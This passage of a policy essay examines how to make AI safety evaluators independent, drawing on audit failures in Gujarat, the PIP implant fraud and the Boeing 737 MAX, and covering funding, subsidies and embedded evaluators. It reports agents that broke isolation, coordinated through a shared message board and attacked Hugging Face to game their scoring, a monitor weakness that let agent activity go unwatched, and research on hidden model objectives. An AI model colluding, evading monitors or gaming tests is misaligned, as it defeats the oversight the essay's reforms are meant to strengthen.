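where V is the value of the client's future business, p is how much a bad report raises the chance of losing it, b is the chance that someone catches a false report, and F is the penalty. Many auditors would tell the truth at a loss, out of professional pride, but a government would be unwise to count on it. It can take away the client's power to punish honesty, which lowers p, or it can raise b or F.

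### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on client-pays audits comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most of them hired and paid a private firm to do it. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

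Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of these for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
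- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

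Late in the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as just within the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

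The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants just inside the particle limit, against 14 per cent in the back-checks. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, as measured in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

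Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The same firms could do honest work when it was in their interest, so the old system failed mainly because of its incentives.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no back-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Auditors who face back-checks but still need clients to hire them have a reason to seem lenient. The experiment also doesn't show whether industry would have paid for the new system, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

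### What carries over to a few developers and scarce experts

The finding about firms that worked under both systems probably applies best to AI evaluation, because a skilled AI evaluator has the same reason as a pollution auditor to avoid upsetting a client. The low fees are also a useful warning sign. If an honest audit takes ten people four months and a developer reports paying $100,000 for one, someone should ask what the auditor left out.

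Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluation. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms with similar skills, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it could use. Only a few organisations could competently examine the systems that a frontier developer uses to monitor its own AI agents, and a lottery might give that job to a biosecurity specialist. A public body could match evaluators to jobs by skill, but developers would then have a reason to lobby it.

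The back-checks would also need to change. Gujarat's engineers measured the same pollutant at the same place with the same kind of equipment, so a consistent gap between their readings and the auditor's pointed to false reporting. But two honest AI evaluators may disagree because one is better at getting a model to misbehave. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second evaluator would reward conventional tests and discourage original ones that might find something new. Back-checks would be safer if they covered matters of fact, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and whether the logs match the report. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model the first evaluator tested, since the model may change in as little as two weeks.

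However, back-checks are more affordable when there are few developers. If ten developers each bought a $2 million audit, repeating a tenth of the work in every audit would cost about $2 million in total, and every auditor would be checked.

Gujarat's plants cleaned up partly because the regulator acted on what it learned. Illinois cannot stop a release over an unfavorable audit, so more truthful reports might do less to change developers' behavior there than they did to change the plants' behavior in Gujarat.

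### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

PIP, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its paperwork. European law required a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm authorised by a member state. Manufacturers paid the notified body and could choose any suitable one in the EU. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a respected German firm.

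In a 2017 case brought by a patient, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance and never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. When French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, several hundred thousand women around the world had the implants.

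TÜV Rheinland was deceived too, and it did roughly what the rules then required, which was to assess PIP's design and quality system. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the product, although it had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A notified body that did more than required would have cost its clients more, and they could have hired another one. The EU now requires surprise audits at least once every five years. The equivalent risk in AI is that an auditor reads the developer's safety policy and interviews the staff but never checks whether the model in use is the one they tested.

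The evaluation of the 737 MAX failed in a different way, because Boeing's own employees did much of it. Sanger is right that Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificate, but the FAA authorises some of the company's engineers to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

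A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, and that the agency had delegated too much to oversee the company properly. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised engineers who answered perceived potential undue pressure. Their careers depended on a company that badly wanted the aircraft in service, although they had no client to lose. Delegation also weakens the regulator over time, because officials who no longer do the detailed work become less able to question it. AI developers' own safety staff are in much the same position as Boeing's engineers, except that usually no agency above them has to sign off.

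### What each remedy costs

If a public body assigns the evaluator, the developer loses the power to punish an evaluator for honest findings. But the body has to be able to tell which evaluators are good, and few governments currently can. The developer may also have to open its most sensitive systems to people it does not trust. It should therefore be able to object to an evaluator for a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest or poor security, but not to choose the replacement.

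A pooled fund would also mean that developers no longer pay their evaluators directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each large developer contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set criteria for evaluators, and choose and pay them.

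A developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending, so total spending on computing would be a fairer basis for contributions. A larger problem is that a voluntary fund needs its contributors to stay. If two of them threaten to leave after a harsh report, the fund has the same reason to be lenient as a single auditor would. A compulsory levy would avoid this, and American national banks already pay fees that finance the federal agency that examines them.

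Koivula and Tlaie take Germany's TÜV associations as their model, because these grew out of an inspection scheme that factory owners set up after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865. The associations have long done useful work on boilers and cars, but the PIP case is a reason to copy the independence the fund would provide rather than TÜV Rheinland's arrangement with its client.

A fixed fee stops evaluators from competing on price. It worked in Gujarat partly because the researchers could estimate the cost of taking a water sample. Nobody knows what a good evaluation of the next frontier model should cost, and a fee that is too low would encourage evaluators to skimp. A published daily rate might work better, with someone other than the developer deciding how many days the evaluation needs.

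Rotating evaluators leaves each one with less future business to lose, and a new team may notice what the last one missed. But the new team has to learn how the developer's systems work, and with so few evaluators, the old one may soon return. Rotation is a weak remedy on its own, since Gujarat's auditors had to rotate and still lied.

Registration is the cheapest option. It lets the public see who the evaluators are and can require them to disclose their interests. But certificates alone did not ensure good audits in Gujarat, where every auditor had one. Registration improves quality only if somebody inspects the evaluators' work and removes the bad ones from the register. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit similar to the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created. It could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.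 They also propose standard contract terms that stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people can move between auditing and industry.

Liability raises the penalty for a false or careless report, but a small non-profit could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and the threat of bankruptcy might deter evaluators, who are already scarce. Liability cases can also be slow. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light. Without accepted standards for AI evaluation, negligence would be even harder to prove. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting evaluators from some legal claims if they follow established best practice. This seems a sensible compromise once such practice exists.

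The laws and bills adopt very little of this. SB 315 requires the developer to "retain a third party" but does not have anyone vet auditors in advance. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, pay a fee and provide information about themselves, which the agency would publish. The public could report misconduct, and the record of complaints could at least inform a later law. Anthropic's draft federal bill also relies on registration, which, as Bullock noted, sets no standard for evaluators. All three would let the developer choose its evaluator.

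### Licensing competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious scheme in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would monitor their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

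Private regulators could pay enough to hire AI specialists, and could change their methods much faster than a legislature can amend a law. England and Wales have a similar system for lawyers, in which a public board oversees several separate regulators.

The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, which would recreate the client-pays problem between developers and regulators. American bank supervision had this weakness before the financial crisis. Banks could change regulator by changing their type of charter, and the agencies were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, shortly before its loans went bad. Congress later abolished that agency.

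Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would catch a lenient regulator by its results. This is plausible for frequent harms, such as car accidents, but much less so for catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator oversees three developers, each of which has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There is a 74 per cent chance that none of them will cause one within ten years, in which case the lax regulator's record will look as good as a strict one's. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to save it from hiring. Regulatory markets seem better suited to ordinary product faults than to the dangers that worry governments most.

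### What an independent evaluator needs to see

Even an evaluator chosen by lottery and paid by the state would learn little if the developer showed it only a finished model. Brundage and colleagues address this problem with four levels of assurance for audits.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Where they would use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company, usually about a particular system | Baseline for frontier AI now |
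| 2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements, and the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Few assumptions, with wide checks on systems and processes | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |

Labels like these would help stop a developer from presenting a short test of one chatbot as proof that the whole company is safe. But they describe only the strength of the evidence, so auditors can still conclude from a level 2 audit that a company is dangerous.

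Moving from the first level to the second requires access that developers have seldom given. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is often safer to give this access inside the developer's offices than over the internet, where attackers could steal an evaluator's credentials. This concern is realistic, since METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

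Being on site also lets evaluators ask the people who built a system how it works and follow up when an answer seems odd. They may notice things that nobody would have thought to send them. But they might also overhear trade secrets, and could later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, supervised access and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

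### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders began working inside frontier developers in 2026, mostly for short periods.

| Where and when | Who went in | How long | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reported in March | One person from METR | Three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor AI agents used inside the company |
| OpenAI, July and August | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit | Six days | How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face |
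| OpenAI, reported in October | One person each from METR and Redwood | Three weeks | The system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour |
| Anthropic, announced in October | Six people from METR | Ongoing | Risks, incidents and company practices |

The METR evaluator who went into Anthropic in March tried to get past the monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Changing one setting made the system misclassify the activity of internal agents, and so much less likely to monitor them. Charnock and colleagues report METR's view that this would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Black-box testing would miss this kind of fault, because the model could answer every test question perfectly while nobody was watching what it did inside the company.

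For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) agreed seven questions with OpenAI in advance, including one that the company asked them to add. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models to analyse the data.

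The investigators could question OpenAI's researchers, and spoke to nine in some depth. They also read, or had software analyse, about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. But they could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. They also had to ask the company for data instead of searching its systems. OpenAI at first gave them only about 285 of the records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators returned twice for more data, which substantially changed their understanding. Their assessment would have been much worse if it had ended after the planned two days.

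Wijk and colleagues concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through a shared message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored so that they could cheat. The investigators say they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents ran on a model that had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. An evaluator's independence from the developer is less valuable if the evaluator has to use the developer's model to read the evidence.

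According to METR, the later three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring also found previously unknown weaknesses. Outsiders who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring systems therefore found weaknesses at both companies. Two tests are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are, but they strongly suggest that the developers had not checked their own monitoring well enough.

### Who controls what evaluators may publish

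An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because the developer can decline to invite it back. V in the formula is then the value of future access, which is high for an evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing unreleased models. The right to publish is therefore as important as the fee.

The terms on which evaluators can publish their findings have improved. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of an open model, a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's post before publication. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the work, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions.

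In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals followed, and Altman promised such evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no specific commitments.

Anthropic acted on its promise within about five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the designs could leak because METR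 may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these designs where the risk justifies it. METR also keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in 2025. They came after some resistance; earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

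Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because it has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses use Claude. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company's accounts.

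OpenAI has admitted evaluators for the three-week test, but METR's list of publications up to early November includes no arrangement there comparable to its standing team at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. A second short visit is useful but falls well short of that. They also want serious unresolved concerns to go to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if the board does nothing.

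One proposal is an exit clause that could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would undo much of the benefit because the public would mostly hear about assessments that went well. If a government accepts such a clause at all, it should at least require the developer to announce that it has withdrawn.

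Clubic reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement, and a developer with something to hide need not start one. Charnock and colleagues add that voluntary assessments can put the companies that agree to them at a disadvantage, because the evaluators' findings may come out in court, while companies that refuse have less to disclose. These problems are a good argument for a law that requires every frontier developer to admit evaluators on similar terms and gives the choice of evaluator to someone other than the developer.

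## Subsidising or rewarding evaluation

A law that requires every developer to give evaluators access could take years to pass, but a government can spend money on evaluation in the meantime. It can pay the developers who buy evaluations or the people who supply them. A tax credit for developers is useful when a test already exists but small firms can't afford it. If nobody knows how to do the test yet, a research grant to a university is more useful.

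| Form of support | Who receives it | Shortage it can relieve |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Developers that pay tax | Willingness to spend on evaluation |
| Voucher | Small developers | Cash for a first evaluation |
| Free testing time | Small developers | Equipment and expert help |
| Grant or computing time | Researchers and evaluators | Test methods |
| Prize | Whoever solves a stated problem | Test methods, if officials can recognise a solution |
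| Purchase commitment | Whoever builds a test that meets a specification | Certain customers for a new test |
| Training places | Future evaluators | Skilled people |

### What a half-price evaluation costs the state

Suppose developers buy 100 evaluations a year at $1 million each, and the government offers to pay half. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.2, close to the RAND estimate for medical care, purchases rise by a factor of 2^0.2, to about 115. The government pays $500,000 towards each, or $57 million in all, and gets 15 extra evaluations. Each extra evaluation costs the government about $3.9 million, nearly four times its full price.

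If the elasticity is −1.5, purchases rise by a factor of 2^1.5, to about 283. The bill is $141 million, but it brings 183 extra evaluations at about $0.8 million each. In general, if the state pays a share s of the price and the elasticity is −η, each extra evaluation costs the state

s / (1 − (1 − s)^η)

times the full price. When η is one, this comes to exactly the full price, whatever share the state pays. When η is below one, the state would do better to commission extra evaluations itself, provided it could get access to the models.

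The cost to the economy is less than the cost to the budget, because most of the $57 million moves from taxpayers to developers. At an elasticity of −0.2, each extra evaluation uses $1 million of work, and raising $3.9 million in tax costs the economy about another $1.2 million if λ is 0.30, for a total of about $2.2 million. At −1.5, the total is about $1.2 million.

Nobody appears to have measured this elasticity for AI safety evaluation, so officials have to judge which case is more likely. The fee is often a small part of what an evaluation might cost a frontier developer. In the earlier example, paying half the fee only cut the developer's total expected cost from $7 million to $6 million. Even if the developer responded strongly to that total, with an elasticity of −1.5, it would buy only 26 per cent more evaluation. Each extra evaluation would then cost the state about 2.4 times the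 fee. The real cost is probably higher, since these companies can already afford the fee.

Small firms probably respond more to tax incentives than large firms do. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) studied British firms close to the size limit for a more generous research tax relief. They could rule out an elasticity smaller than 2 in size, which means that a 1% fall in the cost of research raised patenting by at least about 2%. They thought the response was this strong because smaller firms have more trouble raising money. Safety testing may respond less than research, because a patent can earn money and a safety test usually cannot. Most small firms also build their products on someone else's model, so their evaluations may do the least to prevent a catastrophe, even if they are the cheapest to encourage.

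The formula doesn't work for academic testers because it multiplies full-price purchases, so a laboratory that makes none receives nothing. A university group with $20,000 cannot use a 50 per cent discount on $200,000 of computing and needs a grant for the whole amount.

These calculations also assume that evaluators can take on the extra work. If they can do only 100 evaluations a year, the subsidy will push up their fee until demand falls back to 100. The fee will double to $2 million, developers will still pay $1 million, and the government will spend $100 million for no extra evaluations. Higher fees might eventually attract more evaluators, but paying for their training directly would be faster and cheaper.

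### What Britain's grants have paid for

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in Britain's market for AI assurance, which includes evaluation. It lists four barriers to the market: uncertain quality, scarce skills, poor access to information about AI systems, and too little innovation. Price is not among them, which is a good reason to pay suppliers rather than buyers. The roadmap announced the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, whose first round was due to open in spring 2026.

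It is unclear how much of that money is left. In January 2026 the government signed a £10.5 million contract with the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to run a Centre for AI Measurement until March 2030. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* says the centre is part of the £11 million fund. If the fund covers the whole contract, about £500,000 remains for everyone else. But *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer from the AI minister to Parliament, lists the fund and the centre separately. In late July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the £11 million as money the fund "will issue", and there was no public sign of an award from the promised spring round.

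A measurement institute is a sensible choice for work on the science of testing, although the government chose it without a competition, saying that no other supplier was technically suitable. The published targets are less sensible. According to the contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the centre must produce at least three research outputs a year, a target it could meet with reports that nobody uses. A better target would count the tests that evaluators elsewhere adopt.

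The AI Security Institute has a longer record of giving grants. Its first scheme chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000 to study how AI might disrupt systems such as power grids and financial markets. A second, the £5 million Challenge Fund, offers academics and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 for research on security and misuse. The institute's *Grants* says it normally pays monthly in arrears, which is prudent but difficult for a small non-profit without savings.

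The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs with other governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The money is mainly for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, rather than for evaluation. One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how to design rules and incentives for AI. Some projects may lead to better tests, but most began too recently to judge.

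### Grants, tenders and matchmaking elsewhere

The EU subsidises time at AI testing facilities. Since 2023, the EU and its member states have put more than €220 million into four networks of these facilities, for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. Small firms can use them at a reduced price. For example, a start-up can try its weeding robot on a real farm, which it would struggle to arrange alone. The networks relieve a shortage of places to test, but they have almost nothing to do with frontier models.

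A more relevant example is a 2025 tender by the AI Office, worth about €9 million, for contractors to help evaluate general-purpose models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A tender lets the government specify the work it needs, which a grant mostly leaves to the researcher. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and require the developer to give access. Its contractors may therefore be able to test models that a grantee would need permission to see.

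Singapore has concentrated on introducing buyers of AI testing to suppliers. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the government set up, paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI, including a hospital and a bank. The testers learned that they had to design tests around each use, and that they often had to examine the steps inside an application because they could not tell from its final answers what had gone wrong. Such introductions are more useful to a hospital buying a chatbot than to frontier developers, who already know the evaluators.

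Industry also funds AI safety evaluation through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023 with just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. One grant went to Apollo Research to build monitors for scheming by AI agents, and another to SecureBio to test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm.

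One result of the $10 million fund is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The test has 322 difficult questions about problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent in 2025. The test was good value because it replaced guesswork about the models' knowledge with a measurement that any developer could repeat, though it can't show whether a novice with a model's help could grow a virus.

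The fund's management is a weaker point. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the four developers, now runs the fund itself. SecureBio and another recipient, Faculty, have since become evaluators for Anthropic. There is no sign that this has influenced their work, but public money would give evaluators like these a source of income that their clients do not control.

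### Prizes and promises to buy

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that does not exist yet, at a price fixed in advance. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, for children in poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that three vaccines followed and more than 150 million children received one. The first two were already far along in development, so the scheme is better evidence about expanding supply than about encouraging invention.

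It is harder to know whether a new AI safety test works than whether a vaccine does, because a vaccine trial can count infections. One solution is to give a model a known flaw and see whether the test finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only interact with the model from outside, failed.

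A government could offer a prize for detecting hidden faults in AI models. It might prepare 30 models, each with an even chance of containing a hidden fault, and pay £5 million to the first team that classifies at least 27 correctly. A team that guessed would have about a four in a million chance of winning. Planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones, so the winning method would still need trials on real models. But the government would pay only for a method that had worked at least once, which a grant cannot guarantee. Small teams would still need grants to enter, because only the winner would receive the prize money, and only at the end.

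Britain has a scheme that makes the government an early customer for AI start-ups. Eastern Eye's *British AI start-ups are being offered a route into government* reports that one of the scheme's first four competitions is for testing the security of AI agents. Winners keep their intellectual property and may get some money in advance, which suits small evaluators better than payment in arrears. The first two contracts went to a defence company and a company that makes computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. By early December 2026, the government had therefore not announced any purchase of evaluation through the scheme.

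### Protecting testers from the companies they test

Some rewards cost the government almost nothing. Researchers who try to make a public model misbehave may break the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to close the accounts of, or threaten to sue, people who test in good faith and disclose faults responsibly.

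A developer's promise to protect good-faith researchers is weaker than a law, since the developer decides what counts as good faith. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But that policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone testing whether a chatbot gives advice on poisons.

A legislature could fill these gaps by protecting researchers who report what they find to the developer, stay out of other people's systems and do not publish instructions for causing serious harm. The protection would mostly help academics, who rarely have lawyers. It would apply only to models researchers can already use, so it would not help anyone test a model before release.

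### Preference in public purchasing

A government can also favour evaluated products when it buys AI. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Losing a contract like that would hurt a developer much more than the $3 million fine that Illinois can impose. The government would spend this money anyway, although it may pay higher prices if fewer companies qualify.

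Britain's plans were more modest. Pinsent Masons reported that the government intended to make a free self-assessment tool for managing AI risks part of its purchasing rules. A questionnaire is useful for a small company that has never considered these risks, but it is not outside evaluation. The harder problem is keeping to a requirement for outside evaluation, because a defence ministry that badly wants the best model will be tempted to waive it for the developer whose evaluation matters most.

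### What happened to the legal shield in SB 813

California considered a much larger reward. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an early version of the bill, under which private organisations would have certified AI systems. Certification could have given developers a legal presumption in their favour if someone sued over harm.

The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not keep this protection. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can show the court a good audit, but the injured person can still point out what it missed. The law also makes hiring an auditor voluntary for developers.

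Dropping the presumption was probably right. A developer that expects a 2 per cent chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit would value complete protection at $10 million. That is several times the price of an audit, so the developer would look for the most lenient certifier. Protection would also remove a $10 million incentive to prevent the harm. Under the signed law, an audit helps only as far as it persuades a court, so a demanding audit should be worth more than an easy one. But a benefit this uncertain may persuade few developers to buy an audit.

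SB 813 may matter more for the supply of auditors. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider each organization's expertise, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity. SB 315 lacks this vetting, and a later mandate could require developers to use a designated auditor. But the criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit duty begins, which is probably too late for the first audits there.

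The client-pays problem also remains, because a designated organisation may take a market fee from the company it assesses as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report what its audits found.

### Relabelled tests and projects that would have happened anyway

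Any subsidy for safety testing encourages developers to describe other work as safety testing. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a similar incentive, a lower tax rate for companies that spent enough on research. They estimated that about 24 per cent of reported research spending was really something else. A developer could claim a safety credit for checking that its chatbot is polite, so AI subsidies would be at least as hard to police.

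A good benchmark for a skill measures it, but can also help developers improve it. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* offers up to £4.5 million for data and benchmarks that will "fuel AI industry growth". That is a legitimate aim, but a government that wants safety should name the dangers that qualify for funding and require someone outside the company to do the evaluation. A narrow list may exclude a danger nobody has thought of, so officials should leave some money for unusual proposals.

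The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without its funding. Every applicant will say this is true of their work, which is hard to check in advance but easier afterwards. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so the institute could ask the other 41 teams whether they went ahead anyway.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared American energy start-ups that ranked just above and just below the cut-off for a government grant. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. Larger grants at a later stage had little effect. Energy start-ups can hope for profits that a safety non-profit cannot, but the result suggests giving many small early grants to new evaluators before large grants to established evaluators.

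Even well-chosen grantees may need the developer's permission to do their work, because a grant can pay for computing but cannot make a developer show an outsider its weights or incident records. The British roadmap says companies may refuse to share information for commercial or security reasons, and proposes guidelines on what to share. Guidelines will help companies that are willing to share but unsure what to disclose. For the others, a government needs legal powers, or it can make access for grantees a condition of its own grants, tax credits and contracts with developers.

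### Paying for people before the law requires them

Subsidies can produce the tests and trained people that a mandate needs, even though they cannot make developers use those tests. SB 315, for example, provides no money to train its auditors. This is a strong argument for subsidising methods and training, but not for offering half-price evaluations to companies that can afford the full price.

Training evaluators would be fairly cheap. Training 100 people for two years, at £100,000 each per year, would cost £20 million, less than the Alignment Project. Some would leave to work for developers, who can pay far more. They might still do useful safety work there, but would not be independent. The US government has a similar problem with doctors avoiding poor areas. Its National Health Service Corps pays for medical training in return for at least two years' work where doctors are scarce. A scheme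 for AI evaluators could ask for the same commitment to a public institute or an independent evaluator.

Researchers will also need to believe that the funding will continue. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open in the summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The first round had attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. A researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job for AI evaluation would probably prefer a smaller programme that opened reliably every year.

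## Providing evaluation through a public body

A government that pays to train evaluators could also employ them for work that is too secret or too hard to specify to give to a private firm. But taxpayers would then bear the cost, including λ, and the testing would be only as good as the people the government could hire. Stein and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to decide which evaluations justify the expense.

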